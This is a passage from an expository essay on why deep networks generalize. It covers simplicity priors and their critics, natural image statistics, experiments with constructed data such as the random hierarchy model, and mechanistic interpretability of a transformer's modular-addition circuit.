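Mingard and colleagues partly answer this, because they also predicted the results without using SGD. For each level of complexity, they multiplied its prior probability by (1 − ε)^m, the chance that a function with error ε fits m training examples, taking ε from the most accurate functions at that level. The prediction captured the main features of what SGD learned for three target functions, several training set sizes and both values of σ. This is good evidence that the prior itself matters for these small problems.

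The evidence from images is weaker. As σ increased, test error on MNIST and CIFAR-10 also rose and random networks produced more complex functions, but the networks were too large for Mingard and colleagues to make the same prediction. They were also unable to make the preference for simplicity much stronger, so the experiment only tests the effect of weakening it.

### Tasks where the usual prior does harm

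If a bias toward simplicity helps because it suits the data, it should hurt on data it doesn't suit. In 2024, Damien Teney and others reported that the simplicity bias of common architectures depends heavily on ReLU. Teney, Jiang and colleagues used this finding in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) to look for tasks where another bias works better.

They learned the activation function from data, representing it by straight segments joining about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a network with the activation function fixed. An outer loop then adjusted the points to improve accuracy on held-back training data, and the process repeated with new random weights and a new split of the data. They measured a trained network's complexity by its total variation, which is the sum of the sizes of all the rises and falls in its output along a straight line from one training input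 to another. The total variation is 1 if the output climbs steadily from 0 to 1, and 10 if it climbs to 1 and returns to 0 five times.

| Task | Effect of replacing ReLU with a learned activation function |
|---|---|
| Classifying images (four datasets) | Little or no gain |
| Predicting the class number of the same images as a quantity | Higher accuracy, with more complex functions |
| Classifying records in tables (16 datasets) | Higher accuracy, closing the gap to decision trees; the best level of complexity varied |
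| Addition modulo 27 | Generalization about ten times sooner |

The two image tasks used the same images and differed only in the form of the answer. The ReLU bias was close to the best one found for classification, but not for predicting a number. Whether a bias suits the data therefore depends partly on what the network has to output, so the simplicity of images is not enough to explain why a bias works well.

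On 22 arithmetic and algebra tasks, ReLU networks averaged 19.9% accuracy. Networks with activation functions learned on single tasks averaged 54.0%, and those with one function learned on all the tasks together reached 61.5%.

Teney and colleagues also joined each MNIST digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph so that each image predicted the label during training. ReLU networks relied on the digit, and their accuracy was no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. Another activation function made the network use the photograph at first, but after enough further training the network relied mainly on the digit.

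These experiments show that the activation function affects generalization, but they do not isolate complexity. The outer loop selected for accuracy, and the researchers measured complexity only afterwards. On a dataset of house numbers, networks with ReLU and networks with learned activation functions differed in accuracy at the same complexity, so something else must have contributed. For modular addition, the learned activation function resembled a sine wave. The answers to modular addition also repeat at regular intervals, so the network may have benefited from a built-in repeating pattern rather than a general preference for complexity. One could test this with an equally jagged activation function that does not repeat.

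It is also debatable whether modular addition is complex. Its total variation is high because the answer keeps dropping back to zero, but its description is short: add the numbers, and subtract 27 if the total is 27 or more. A preference for short programs would therefore favour this function, even though a preference for low total variation would count against it.

### A soft preference for simplicity

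Wilson generalizes from the simplicity prior. To avoid overfitting, he recommends allowing complex functions but preferring simpler ones whenever both fit the data, whereas the classical rule of thumb is to forbid complex functions. He calls this preference a soft inductive bias and uses it to account for several other puzzles about deep learning.

His main example is a polynomial with a penalty that grows with the power of x:

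penalty = γ × w₁² + γ² × w₂² + γ³ × w₃² + …

where w₁, w₂ and so on are the coefficients and γ is greater than 1. Suppose the training points are (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Both y = x and y = x³ fit them perfectly. With γ = 2, the penalty is 2 for y = x and 8 for y = x³. (A mixture can cost a little less, but the cheapest mixture of the two, 0.8x + 0.2x³, is still mostly the straight line.) In Wilson's experiments, a polynomial of degree 15 with such a penalty did at least as well as an unpenalized one of degree 2 or 15, on three problems and at every size of training set. A similar polynomial of degree 150 could also fit pure noise, much as deep networks do.

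For the theory, Wilson uses a version of the prior-based bound that allows for training errors:

true error ≤ training error + √((K × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here K is the Kolmogorov complexity of the learned function, and the size of the compressed network gives an upper limit on it. The argument is that large networks can fit almost anything but tend to learn functions with short descriptions. Wilson adds that real data also tend to have short descriptions, so he does not rely on the network's tendency alone.

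### Simple classes and simple functions

Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that explanations of this kind have a gap. The classical theorems are about simple classes of functions, where "simple" means low capacity. The new explanations rely on the simplicity of individual functions, measured by norm, smoothness or description length, and the classical theorems do not connect those properties to good generalization.

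A class of functions can be simple even when each function in it is complex. Suppose someone generates 1,000 lookup tables at random before seeing any data, each assigning an arbitrary label to every possible image. Each table is extremely complex, but the class is tiny. If one of them fitted 50,000 training examples, its true error would almost certainly be below 0.02%. Conversely, the curves sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, α, yet as a class they have infinite capacity.

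Sterkenburg and colleagues also point out that the simplicity of a single function depends on the language used to describe it. Wilson's polynomial illustrates this. Suppose we record the inputs as z = x³ instead of x. The three training points stay the same, because −1, 0 and 1 are their own cubes. The same penalty now favours y = z over y = z³. But y = z is the curve y = x³, which we counted as more complex before, and it predicts 8 instead of 2 at x = 2.

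Switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes a function's Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the function, because adding a translator lets programs in one language run in the other. This difference stops mattering with unlimited data, but with 50,000 examples, a 10-kilobyte translator is enough to raise the upper bound on the error rate by more than 1. Practical measures such as weight norm lack even a fixed limit on how much they can change with the choice of description.

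They conclude that an appeal to "simplicity" has replaced the justification a theorem used to provide. "Prefer low-norm functions" is a substantive assumption about which functions predict well, stated in one particular language, even though it sounds like Occam's razor, the old advice to prefer simpler explanations.

### Whether the prior-based bound closes the gap

The prior-based bound connects a property of an individual function to its error, so it seems to be a counterexample. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that its tightness depends on an assumption about the learning problem. They make the same point about Lotfi and colleagues' compression bounds.

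This reply is right about what explains the low limit but overstates what the theorem needs. Once someone has fixed a prior and found an interpolator with K = 10,000, the 14% limit follows without assuming that the world is simple. The assumption is needed to explain why such an interpolator exists. Similarly, in the classical theory, low capacity guarantees a small generalization gap, but the error is low only if the class contains a good function. Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that the classical theorems do not explain why the class contains one.

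With a low-capacity class, we know before seeing any data that the gap between training and test error will be small, but with a broad prior over functions, we have to see whether a function with high prior probability fits the data.

The bound also does not justify favouring simple functions as such. If the prior favoured the lookup tables, they would get the same guarantee, because the theorem depends on prior probability. The theorem can even be restated in terms of classes, because the functions with probability 2^(−K) or more form a class of at most 2^K members. Pakman and colleagues describe guess and check this way, as a choice from a class whose effective size is one divided by the chance that a single guess succeeds. An explanation of generalization therefore has to show that the network's prior gives high probability to functions that suit the data, and calling those functions simple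 does not show this.

### Three ways to justify the preference

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three ways of supplying the missing premise, without endorsing any of them.

One way to fill the gap is to hold that the world is simple. The philosopher E. K. Chen, for example, proposes as a basic principle of reasoning that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. Sterkenburg and colleagues find so general a claim hard to believe. They allow that the success of machine learning might be evidence that the world is simple, but note that this infers simplicity from the success instead of using simplicity to explain it. The results on tables and modular addition also show that, if "simple" means "low total variation", the world is not simple in every domain where people use networks.

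The data may also be simple because of how people prepare it. Researchers choose what to record, standardize it and sort it into categories, which may leave patterns that a network can easily find. CIFAR-10 is a plausible case, because people selected small photographs that each clearly belong to one of ten classes. The idea is less convincing for language models, which train on huge amounts of text that nobody prepared for the purpose.

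The most modest approach is to defend a particular preference for a particular domain, as Batterman and Woodward do for images by appealing to their statistical structure. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this a retreat because it gives up the generality of the classical theory. For a causal explanation, though, the narrower claim is an advantage because it is easier to test than the claim that all of nature is simple. If a bias helps because it suits a certain regularity in images, it should stop helping when someone removes that regularity from the training and test images.

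## What the data contribute, and tests with constructed data

Researchers have to know which regularities images have before they can remove one. Batterman and Woodward describe several that they think networks exploit. These are hard to change one at a time in real photographs, so other researchers build artificial datasets in which they can change a chosen property while keeping the network and its training the same. Such experiments give unusually clean causal evidence, but their results may not carry over to real images and text.

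### Regularities in natural images

Batterman and Woodward argue that the classical guarantee cannot explain why networks succeed on photographs, because it covers every possible distribution and photographs come from a very particular kind.

Some of their evidence dates from the 1990s, when Daniel Ruderman and William Bialek photographed trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey park. They measured how much the contrast varied at each spatial frequency k. Low frequencies correspond to large features such as tree trunks, and high ones to fine detail such as leaves. The result followed a power law:

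power at frequency k = A / k^1.81

where A reflects the overall contrast. Doubling the frequency therefore divides the power by about 3.5, whatever frequency one starts from. In this sense the photographs have the same statistics at every zoom level. When Ruderman and Bialek averaged the pixels in blocks of up to 32 × 32, the distribution of contrast kept its shape. Ruderman later turned every pixel black or white, and the exponent only changed from 1.81 to 1.80.

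Ruderman explained the law with a simple model. Imagine dropping cardboard shapes at random places on the ground, each painted a single shade of grey, so that some partly cover others. The brightness is constant within a shape and jumps at its edges. For two points a distance x apart,

correlation = C₀ × probability that both points lie on the same shape

where C₀ is a constant. If the shapes come in all sizes in the right proportions, this probability follows a power law, and so does the correlation. Smooth regions with sharp edges are therefore enough to produce the law, provided they occur at every scale.

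Batterman and Woodward connect this to the training algorithm's preference for low-norm functions, which mostly change gradually. They also argue that networks have to use correlations among three or more pixels to tell one kind of object from another. Part of their evidence is a study by Noam Levi and Yaron Oz of covariance matrices, which record how strongly each pair of pixels varies together. For MNIST, CIFAR-10 and other datasets, the eigenvalues of these matrices also followed a power law, unlike those of uncorrelated noise.

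This evidence does not support the conclusion about three or more pixels. Levi and Oz also generated correlated Gaussian data (random numbers from a multidimensional bell curve) that followed the same power law. Means and covariances completely determine a Gaussian distribution, so these data have no further structure among triples of pixels. The power law therefore shows that pairs of pixels are correlated, but not whether triples have any further structure.

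### Pairs and triples of pixels

Batterman and Woodward report a more direct comparison, made with Stephan Wojtowytsch, using the handwritten digits of MNIST. They first made every pixel black or white. For each digit, they calculated the probability that two pixels a given shift apart are both white, averaged over all images and positions. They then added a third pixel at a fixed shift of (4, 8) from the first and calculated the probability that all three are white. The plots for different digits, such as fours and sevens, were easier to tell apart with three pixels than with two.

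The comparison suggests that triples carry useful information, but it did not involve training a classifier on either set of probabilities. It also understates what pairs can contribute, because averaging over positions discards where in the image each pair lies, which a covariance matrix keeps. In an experiment described below, some networks trained only on the means and covariances of each class did fairly well on real photographs.

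Batterman and Woodward also cite work by Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney on the weights of trained networks. At the start of training, the eigenvalues calculated from a layer's weights look like those of a matrix of random numbers. By the end, their distribution has a heavy tail, meaning very large values are much more common. Batterman and Woodward take this as a sign that the weights have absorbed the correlations in the data. But training might produce heavy tails whatever the data are like. One could check this by training the same networks on data without a power law.

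### Images and tables

If networks succeed because they suit the regularities of images, they should do worse on data that lack those regularities. Batterman and Woodward give the example of tables of records. In a table of bank customers, the column next to a person's age might contain their postcode, and there is no reason for the two numbers to be similar. Batterman and Woodward cite studies from 2022 in which networks did worse on tables than methods based on decision trees, which predict by applying a series of simple tests to the values in the columns.

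Teney and colleagues later closed the gap on 16 datasets by replacing ReLU, so the earlier results are weak evidence for the broad claim that neural networks are unsuited to tables. The earlier weakness came at least partly from a poor match between tables and one common design, which supports the view that the match matters.

The comparison is also fat-handed, because tables can differ from images in many ways besides smoothness, such as the number of examples and the amount of label noise. Even a large difference in accuracy would not show that smoothness was responsible.

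### Can we redescribe the data as part of the learner?

A referee objected that one could restate Batterman and Woodward's facts about images as facts about the network. If a network tends to learn low-norm functions, and these suit images, we could say that it effectively learns only functions from a small class, and the explanation would again be about capacity.

Batterman and Woodward accept that such a restatement is sometimes possible, but deny that it makes the data irrelevant. A network trained on random labels has the same architecture and preference for low norms as one trained on true labels. With random labels, even the lowest-norm function that fits presumably has quite a high norm, and it predicts new labels no better than chance. So whether the preference leads to good predictions depends on the data, however we describe the preference.

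The reply is stronger with Sterkenburg and colleagues' distinction between restricting a learner to certain functions and giving it a preference for them. Networks that can fit random labels are not restricted to low-norm functions. They learn such functions only when the data allow it, so any description of the "effective class" already contains information about the data.

Some properties of data also cannot be restated this way at all. Few photographs show something halfway between a cat and a dog, which makes the classes easier to separate. Someone could add many ambiguous photographs to a dataset without changing which functions the network can express. Since we can change the data and the learner separately, they satisfy Woodward's independent fixability condition and can count as distinct causes.

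### Why researchers construct data

Simon and colleagues write that data distributions "have defied simple characterization". This hinders causal tests, because nobody can write down the distribution of real photographs, change one term and draw a new training set.

With constructed data, the researcher writes the procedure that generates the data. They can change one number in it, keep the architecture and training settings fixed, and generate as many new examples as they need to measure the error accurately. The change affects the trained network only through its training data, so the test avoids the problem with changing weight decay or step size, which alters the training process itself. The remaining difficulty is that one change to the procedure may alter several properties of the data.

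### Copies of CIFAR-10 that keep chosen statistics

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, stayed close to real data. They made copies of CIFAR-10 that matched the original in some statistics and not in others:

1. For each of the ten classes, calculate the average image and the covariance matrix of the pixels.
2. Draw new images for the class from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance. This copy has no other structure within a class.
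3. Make more realistic copies with generative networks, which learn to produce images resembling those they were trained on.
4. Train the same network, from the same starting weights, on the original images and on each copy. Test it on real CIFAR-10 images every time.

The table shows how far into training a ResNet-18 trained on a copy still did as well on real images as one trained on the originals. One pass through the 50,000 images takes about 390 steps, and training lasted 200 passes.

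| Training images | What they share with CIFAR-10 | Accuracy matched for |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian copy | Mean and covariance of each class | About 50 steps |
| Copy from ten small generative networks, one per class | Nearly the same means and covariances, and some further structure | About 1,000 steps |
| Copy from a large generative model | More of the further structure | About 2,000 steps |

For the first 50 steps, then, the network learned nothing useful from real images that it could not have learned from their means and covariances alone. After that, the images' additional structure began to affect what it learned. Refinetti and colleagues conjecture that networks trained with SGD generally use simple statistics first and more complicated ones later.

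They worked out why this happens for a single artificial neuron that separates two classes. Early in training, its weights point in the direction

mean of class A − mean of class B

Later they approach

(covariance within the classes)⁻¹ × (mean of class A − mean of class B)

Suppose the class means differ by 1 on each of two uncorrelated inputs, but the first input has a variance of 4 within each class and the second a variance of 1. The neuron first gives both inputs equal weight. It then learns to give the second, more reliable input four times as much weight as the first. Statistics beyond the covariance improve the weights further. The boundary between the classes remains a straight line, so the neuron uses more complicated statistics without learning a more complicated kind of function.

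The order does not depend on random starting weights. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet learned faster but went through the same stages. However, the usefulness of each statistic did depend on the architecture. A two-layer fully connected network eventually did better on real images after training on the Gaussian copy than on the copy from the ten small generative networks, while the reverse was true for the convolutional LeNet.

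These experiments show which statistics of the training images help a network classify real ones, but they do not show that images without the additional structure are harder to generalize from. When a network is trained on the Gaussian copy and tested on photographs, the mismatch between the two distributions could by itself raise its error. One would also have to test the network on new images from the Gaussian copy to find out whether the additional structure makes generalization easier.

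### Inputs generated from a few hidden variables

A photograph in CIFAR-10 consists of 3,072 numbers, but researchers estimate that the images vary in only about 35 independent ways. For MNIST the estimate is about 14, out of 784 pixels. Goldt, Mézard and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks*, built this property into artificial data. Their recipe for one example is:

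1. Draw D hidden numbers c₁, c₂, …, c_D from a bell curve.
2. Use them to mix D fixed patterns F₁, F₂, …, F_D, each N pixels long, and apply a simple function f to every pixel:

   input = f((c₁F₁ + c₂F₂ + … + c_DF_D) / √D)

3. Calculate the label by feeding the hidden numbers into a small fixed network, the teacher.

The network being trained receives only the N pixels and the label. To predict well, it has to recover the relevant information about the hidden numbers from the pixels.

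Goldt and colleagues derived equations for the test error of two-layer networks and checked them against simulations with 25 to 200 hidden numbers. The final error rose with D/N, the ratio of hidden numbers to pixels. Changing the learning rate had little effect on it, and giving the network more units than the teacher helped only slightly. In this setting, a property of the data affected the final error far more than the learning rate, which theorists often emphasize.

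The recipe also separates two properties that occur together in real images, hidden structure in the inputs and labels that depend on that structure. Goldt and colleagues trained many networks for a single pass on each of several datasets, then recorded how often each training image was classified correctly. On CIFAR-10, some images were classified correctly by almost all the networks and others by almost none.

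| Dataset | Inputs | Labels calculated from | Consistently easy and hard examples? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs | – | Yes |
| Unstructured | Independent random numbers | The inputs | No |
| Structured inputs only | Generated from hidden numbers | The inputs | Yes |
| Structured inputs and labels | Generated from hidden numbers | The hidden numbers | Yes |
| Photographs or artificial inputs with shuffled labels | As above | Nothing | No |

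Structured inputs were enough to produce easy and hard examples, as long as the labels had some relation to the inputs, even if they did not depend directly on the hidden numbers. Experiments on CIFAR-10 alone could not have shown this, because both properties are always present there.

However, the result about D/N does not address the original puzzle about interpolators. Those simulations used each example only once, so the network had no fixed training set to memorize. The model also reveals little about depth, because the theory covers only two-layer networks.

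### The random hierarchy model

In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) designed a task to show what depth contributes. They trained networks to zero training loss, so the experiments are about networks that interpolate the training data.

Their random hierarchy model generates an input from its label, somewhat as a grammar generates a sentence. In a two-level version, the label "cat" might produce either (face, body) or (back, tail). "Face" might then produce either (eye, ear) or (nose, whisker), and the other parts would have their own rules. The network receives only the resulting string of four small features. Pairs that come from the same higher-level feature, like (eye, ear) and (nose, whisker), are synonyms, and swapping one for the other never changes the label. The real model uses abstract symbols. The researchers choose its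 rules at random, with the constraint that no pair can come from two different features, and then keep them fixed.

The recipe has five numbers: the number of classes n, the number of levels L, the number of synonyms m for each feature, the number of parts s that each feature produces, and the number of symbols v available at each level. The input has s^L symbols, so its length grows exponentially with the number of levels.

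Convolutional networks with more layers than the hierarchy has levels learned the task with about

n × m^L

training examples. Deep fully connected networks gave similar results, so the success did not depend on convolution. Two-layer networks needed a number of examples proportional to the number of all possible inputs, which is

n × m^((s^L − 1)/(s − 1))

The table gives both numbers for n = m = v = 8 and s = 2.

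| Levels | Input length | Examples a deep network needs | Possible inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 512 | 4,096 |
| 3 | 8 | 4,096 | About 17 million |
| 4 | 16 | 32,768 | About 281 trillion |

Cagnetta and colleagues tested two-layer networks only on two levels, so the contrast in the lower rows is an extrapolation. But they judged these networks by an easier standard, requiring an error below 70% of the error from guessing, compared with 10% for deep networks.

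Depth was not sufficient either, because a network has to learn new features to benefit from it. Deep networks trained in a way that leaves their internal features almost unchanged again needed a huge number of examples, even when their layers matched the hierarchy.

### Why n × m^L examples are enough

A network can discover synonyms from how often pairs of features appear in each class. Because the rules are random, a pair such as (eye, ear) will appear more often in some classes than in others. Its synonym (nose, whisker) comes from the same higher-level feature, so it has the same frequency in each class as (eye, ear). If the network detects these frequencies, it can treat the two pairs alike, replace both with a single feature and repeat the process one level up.

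The question is how many examples make the frequencies visible. For a given class and position, there are m^L ways to apply the rules, spread over mv possible pairs. Each pair therefore comes up m^L/(mv) times on average, and random variation around an average of this size is roughly

signal ≈ 1 / √(m^L / (mv))

A training set with P examples contains about P/(n × mv) with a particular class and a particular pair in that position. The frequency estimated from them has an error of roughly

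noise ≈ 1 / √(P / (n × mv))

Setting the two equal gives P = n × m^L, the number that Cagnetta and colleagues found in their experiments. They also measured how much a network's internal activity changed when they swapped synonyms in the input. This sensitivity dropped at about the same number of examples.

They then tested the explanation by modifying the task so that every pair appears equally often in every class, at every level. The best-known case is parity, where the label depends on whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. You can't infer anything about the label from two positions alone, because the other positions are equally likely to make the total odd or even.

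On the modified task, the test error of deep convolutional networks stayed close to that of guessing, especially with more than two symbols per level, even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. The architecture still matched the hierarchy, and the labels still followed from fixed rules. By Lipton's difference condition, the hierarchy therefore cannot explain why the same kind of network learned the original task and not this one; the difference was due to the correlations between small features and labels.

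Correlations alone are not enough either, because the two-layer networks were also trained on data with these correlations and still needed a large share of all possible inputs. The hierarchy model can therefore be used to answer a fairly complete set of what-if questions about how the required number of examples would change with more synonyms, more levels, a shallower network or no correlations.

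### Extensions in 2025 and 2026

In the original model, each of a feature's m rules is equally likely. In real text, a few words are very common and most are rare. In *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025) made the rule probabilities at one level similarly uneven, with the k-th most common rule having a probability proportional to 1/k^(1+a).

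When the classes use the same number of symbols v as the other levels, a network needs about

v × m^(L−1) / f

examples to learn a rule with probability f. A rule that applies 1% of the time therefore takes ten times as many examples as one that applies 10% of the time. Instead of dropping suddenly, the classification error now falls gradually as the network learns rarer and rarer rules. Once P is well above v × m^(L−1), it is approximately

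error ≈ s^(L−1) × (P / (v × m^(L−1)))^(−a/(1+a))

If a = 1, quadrupling the data halves the error. The hierarchy determines how much data the network needs before this decline begins, and the unevenness of the rules determines how fast the error falls. The error of convolutional networks trained on the modified data closely followed the predicted curves.

The result was different when the task was to predict the last symbol of a string from the others, as a language model does. In that task, the hierarchy determined the overall rate of improvement, and uneven rules affected only the details of the learning curve. The same change to the data can thus matter much more for one task than for another, so a claim that some property of data explains generalization should specify the task.

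The evidence for the original model came from experiments and approximate calculations. In *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) proved that, under mild conditions on the rules, a deep convolutional network can learn the task from m^L examples, up to a small correction in the exponent. The claim that shallow networks need vastly more is still a conjecture.

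Ren and colleagues' proof is for a network trained one layer at a time, which they designed knowing how many parts each feature produces. The proof therefore shows that gradient descent can learn the hierarchy, but not whether ordinary training of all layers at once works for the same reason. One of their jointly sufficient conditions is that the label is correlated with the lower-level parts of the input. This agrees with the experiment in which removing those correlations made deep networks fail, although they do not claim that their conditions are necessary.

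*Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026) proves a related result for residual networks, whose layers add their output to their input. It also trains them layer by layer. To argue that assuming a hierarchy is realistic, it models how the text, images and videos that people put online could come to have one.

### When one change alters several properties

Even in constructed data, it can be hard to tell which property made the difference. Increasing m in the hierarchy model gives each feature more synonyms, but it also increases the number of possible inputs and, with more than one level, weakens the correlation between each pair and the label. Adding a level also makes the input longer. The version without correlations is more informative because it removes the correlations and can leave the number of synonyms and levels unchanged. One could also weaken the correlations in stages.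 If the correlations are the cause, the number of examples needed should rise at each stage.

Statisticians describe a distribution by its cumulants. The first is the mean, the second is the covariance, and each later one captures correlations among a larger group of pixels that the earlier ones do not account for. Ideally, Refinetti and colleagues would have made a copy of the real images with the correct first three cumulants and no others, then one with the first four, and so on. This is impossible because, by a theorem, a distribution with any nonzero cumulant beyond the second has infinitely many nonzero ones.

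Adding correlations among three pixels to the Gaussian copy therefore always adds more complicated correlations too. Generative networks avoid this problem by copying many statistics at once, but then it is unclear which of them matter. The labels in the most realistic copy came from a trained classifier, which is another difference from the original.

### From constructed data to real data

A cause that operates in constructed data may not operate in real data. The hierarchy model has no noise or ambiguity, and its features never move. Nearby symbols also need not be similar, so a network cannot rely on the smoothness that Batterman and Woodward describe. Real photographs might offer a network several ways to succeed, so removing correlations like those in the model might do much less harm.

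Networks may also fail to learn a hierarchy that is present in the data. Cagnetta and colleagues mention in their 2025 paper that, when a hierarchical and a non-hierarchical rule fit the training data equally well, language models do not consistently learn the hierarchical one.

Researchers can connect artificial and real data by looking for the same behaviour in both. Goldt and colleagues found that larger two-layer networks at first do no better than small ones but later outperform them, both on their artificial data and on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. This similarity makes their model more plausible, but different causes can produce similar learning curves.

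A numerical prediction would be stronger evidence. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated how many examples CIFAR-10 should require, assuming three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms per feature. With ten classes, the formula gives between 1,250 and 33,750 examples, which they consider comparable to what modern networks need. But they chose the numbers of levels and synonyms because they seemed reasonable and did not measure them. With four levels and 15 synonyms, the formula gives about 506,000. A real test would require measuring the number of levels and synonyms in photographs independently.

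The most direct approach is to remove the same property from real data and see whether the error changes as it did in the constructed data. For example, Zhang and Louis rearranged the pixels in MNIST digits, which raised ResNet-50's error from about 2% to about 5% but did not affect a fully connected network. The rearrangement destroys the similarity between neighbouring pixels but is reversible, so the images keep all their information about the label.

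The rearrangement also leaves the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix unchanged, because it only reorders the rows and columns. The power law that Levi and Oz found in those eigenvalues therefore cannot explain the difference between 2% and 5%. The local arrangement of pixels can explain it, and matters only for the network whose filters rely on it. An error of 5% is still far better than guessing, so good generalization on handwritten digits does not require local smoothness.

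Researchers could run a similar test of correlations among three or more pixels by both training and testing networks on the Gaussian copy of CIFAR-10. Some images in the copy may be impossible to classify with certainty, but researchers can calculate the lowest possible error because they know the exact distribution of each class. If networks came as close to that limit as they do with other data, they would not need correlations among three or more pixels to generalize, even though they use them when available.

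For language, Cagnetta and colleagues suggest testing whether a network's internal activity stays the same when one swaps synonyms. This would only show that real networks have the kind of features the hierarchy model predicts. To test the cause, one would have to alter real text so that synonyms no longer share the same relation to the words being predicted, change as little else as possible, and check whether networks then need more text to reach the same error.

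## Whether reverse-engineered circuits explain generalization

Experiments with constructed data show which properties of a dataset affect the error, but not how a trained network uses those properties. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out from the network's weights and activity. Some of their most complete results are for small networks that learn modular addition. In these networks they have found a circuit, a part of the network that carries out a particular computation. The circuit explains why such a network gives correct answers for pairs of numbers that were not in its training data, but not why training produced the circuit.

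### Parts, activities and organization

In 2000, the philosophers Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver proposed that we explain a phenomenon by describing its mechanism: the parts, what each part does, and how they are organized. To explain how the heart moves blood, for example, we describe chambers that contract, valves that open and close, and the order in which this happens.

Craver later proposed a test, mutual manipulability, for whether a part belongs to a mechanism. Changing the part must change what the whole does, and vice versa. For example, damage to the hippocampus, a brain region, impairs people's ability to form new memories, and memorizing a list changes its activity. Stopping the heart also prevents memorizing, but memorizing has little effect on the heart, so the heart is only a background condition.

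The second half of the test does not use an intervention in Woodward's sense. Hippocampal activity is part of memorizing, so the two are not a separate cause and effect. A mechanistic explanation describes what a behaviour consists of.

### How a small network adds

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon fitted these, but needed about 10,000 epochs to do well on the rest.

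They concluded that the network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. With five numbers instead of 113, each step is 72°, so 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°. The angles add up to 504°. Subtracting a full turn leaves 144°, the angle for 2, which is the correct answer to 3 + 4 modulo 5.

The network works with sines and cosines instead of angles. Let p be the modulus and w = 2πk/p, where the frequency k says how many steps around the circle separate one number from the next. The algorithm is:

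1. Convert the inputs a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. Combine them using trigonometric identities:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. Give each possible answer c the score

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

4. Add up the scores from several frequencies and choose the answer with the highest total.

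A cosine is at most 1, and it equals 1 when c is the correct answer. The table gives the scores for 3 + 4 modulo 5.

| Possible answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

With 113 numbers, frequency 1 alone would barely separate the correct answer, which would score 1, from an answer off by one, which would score 0.998. The trained network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and an answer off by one would score about −2.

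### Removing parts of the circuit

Nanda and colleagues tested this description with ablations, which remove part of a network's computation or replace it with something simpler. The final scores depend on ten patterns of neuron activity, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency.

| Change to the trained network | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with trigonometric formulas | 3% higher |
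| Remove everything except the key frequencies from the scores | 70% lower |
| Keep only the ten patterns | 50% lower |
| Remove the ten patterns | Rises to 5.27 |

Without the ten patterns, the network does no better than guessing, which would give a loss of 4.73. Removing any one key frequency also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not raise it at all.

These interventions are cleaner than changing weight decay because they happen after training and leave the rest of the network alone. The circuit also passes the other half of Craver's test, since changing the input numbers makes its neurons' activity rise and fall in the expected waves.

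### The circuit forms before accuracy rises

Nanda and colleagues then applied two of these ablations to earlier stages of training. One keeps only the key frequencies and measures the loss. The other removes the key frequencies and measures the loss on the training pairs, which stays low if the network has memorized those pairs.

| Epochs | Ordinary loss | Loss with only the key frequencies | Training loss without them |
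|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Falls on training pairs, high on others | High | Falls |
| 1,400–9,400 | Barely changes | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly on unseen pairs | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During the middle phase, the network increasingly relied on the circuit for pairs it had already memorized. Accuracy on unseen pairs rose only later. According to the paper, this happened when weight decay removed what remained of the memorized solution.

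The measures do not predict when a new network will generalize, because the key frequencies come from the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that researchers typically apply such measures to earlier stages of training in retrospect.

### One algorithm or several?

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, argued that some networks add in a different way. They named the method of adding angles the Clock and the alternative the Pizza. A Pizza network averages the two points on the circle and doubles the angle of the result. On a clock face, the point midway between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and doubling that angle gives 4. This fails for opposite numbers such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle and has no direction. The score therefore has an extra factor that depends on the distance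 between the inputs:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The factor is 0.87 for the pair 1 and 3, and zero for the pair 1 and 7. Attention is how a transformer combines information from different inputs. In a transformer with its attention held constant, this formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. With one circle, the network answered only 32.8% of pairs correctly. With three, it reached 91.4%, because numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another.

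Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded one trained network of each kind and examined the inputs to its neurons. In both networks, the inputs formed the filled disc that averaging produces rather than the circle that a Clock would produce. They conclude that the two architectures implement the same algorithm and that the Clock does not arise naturally in practice.

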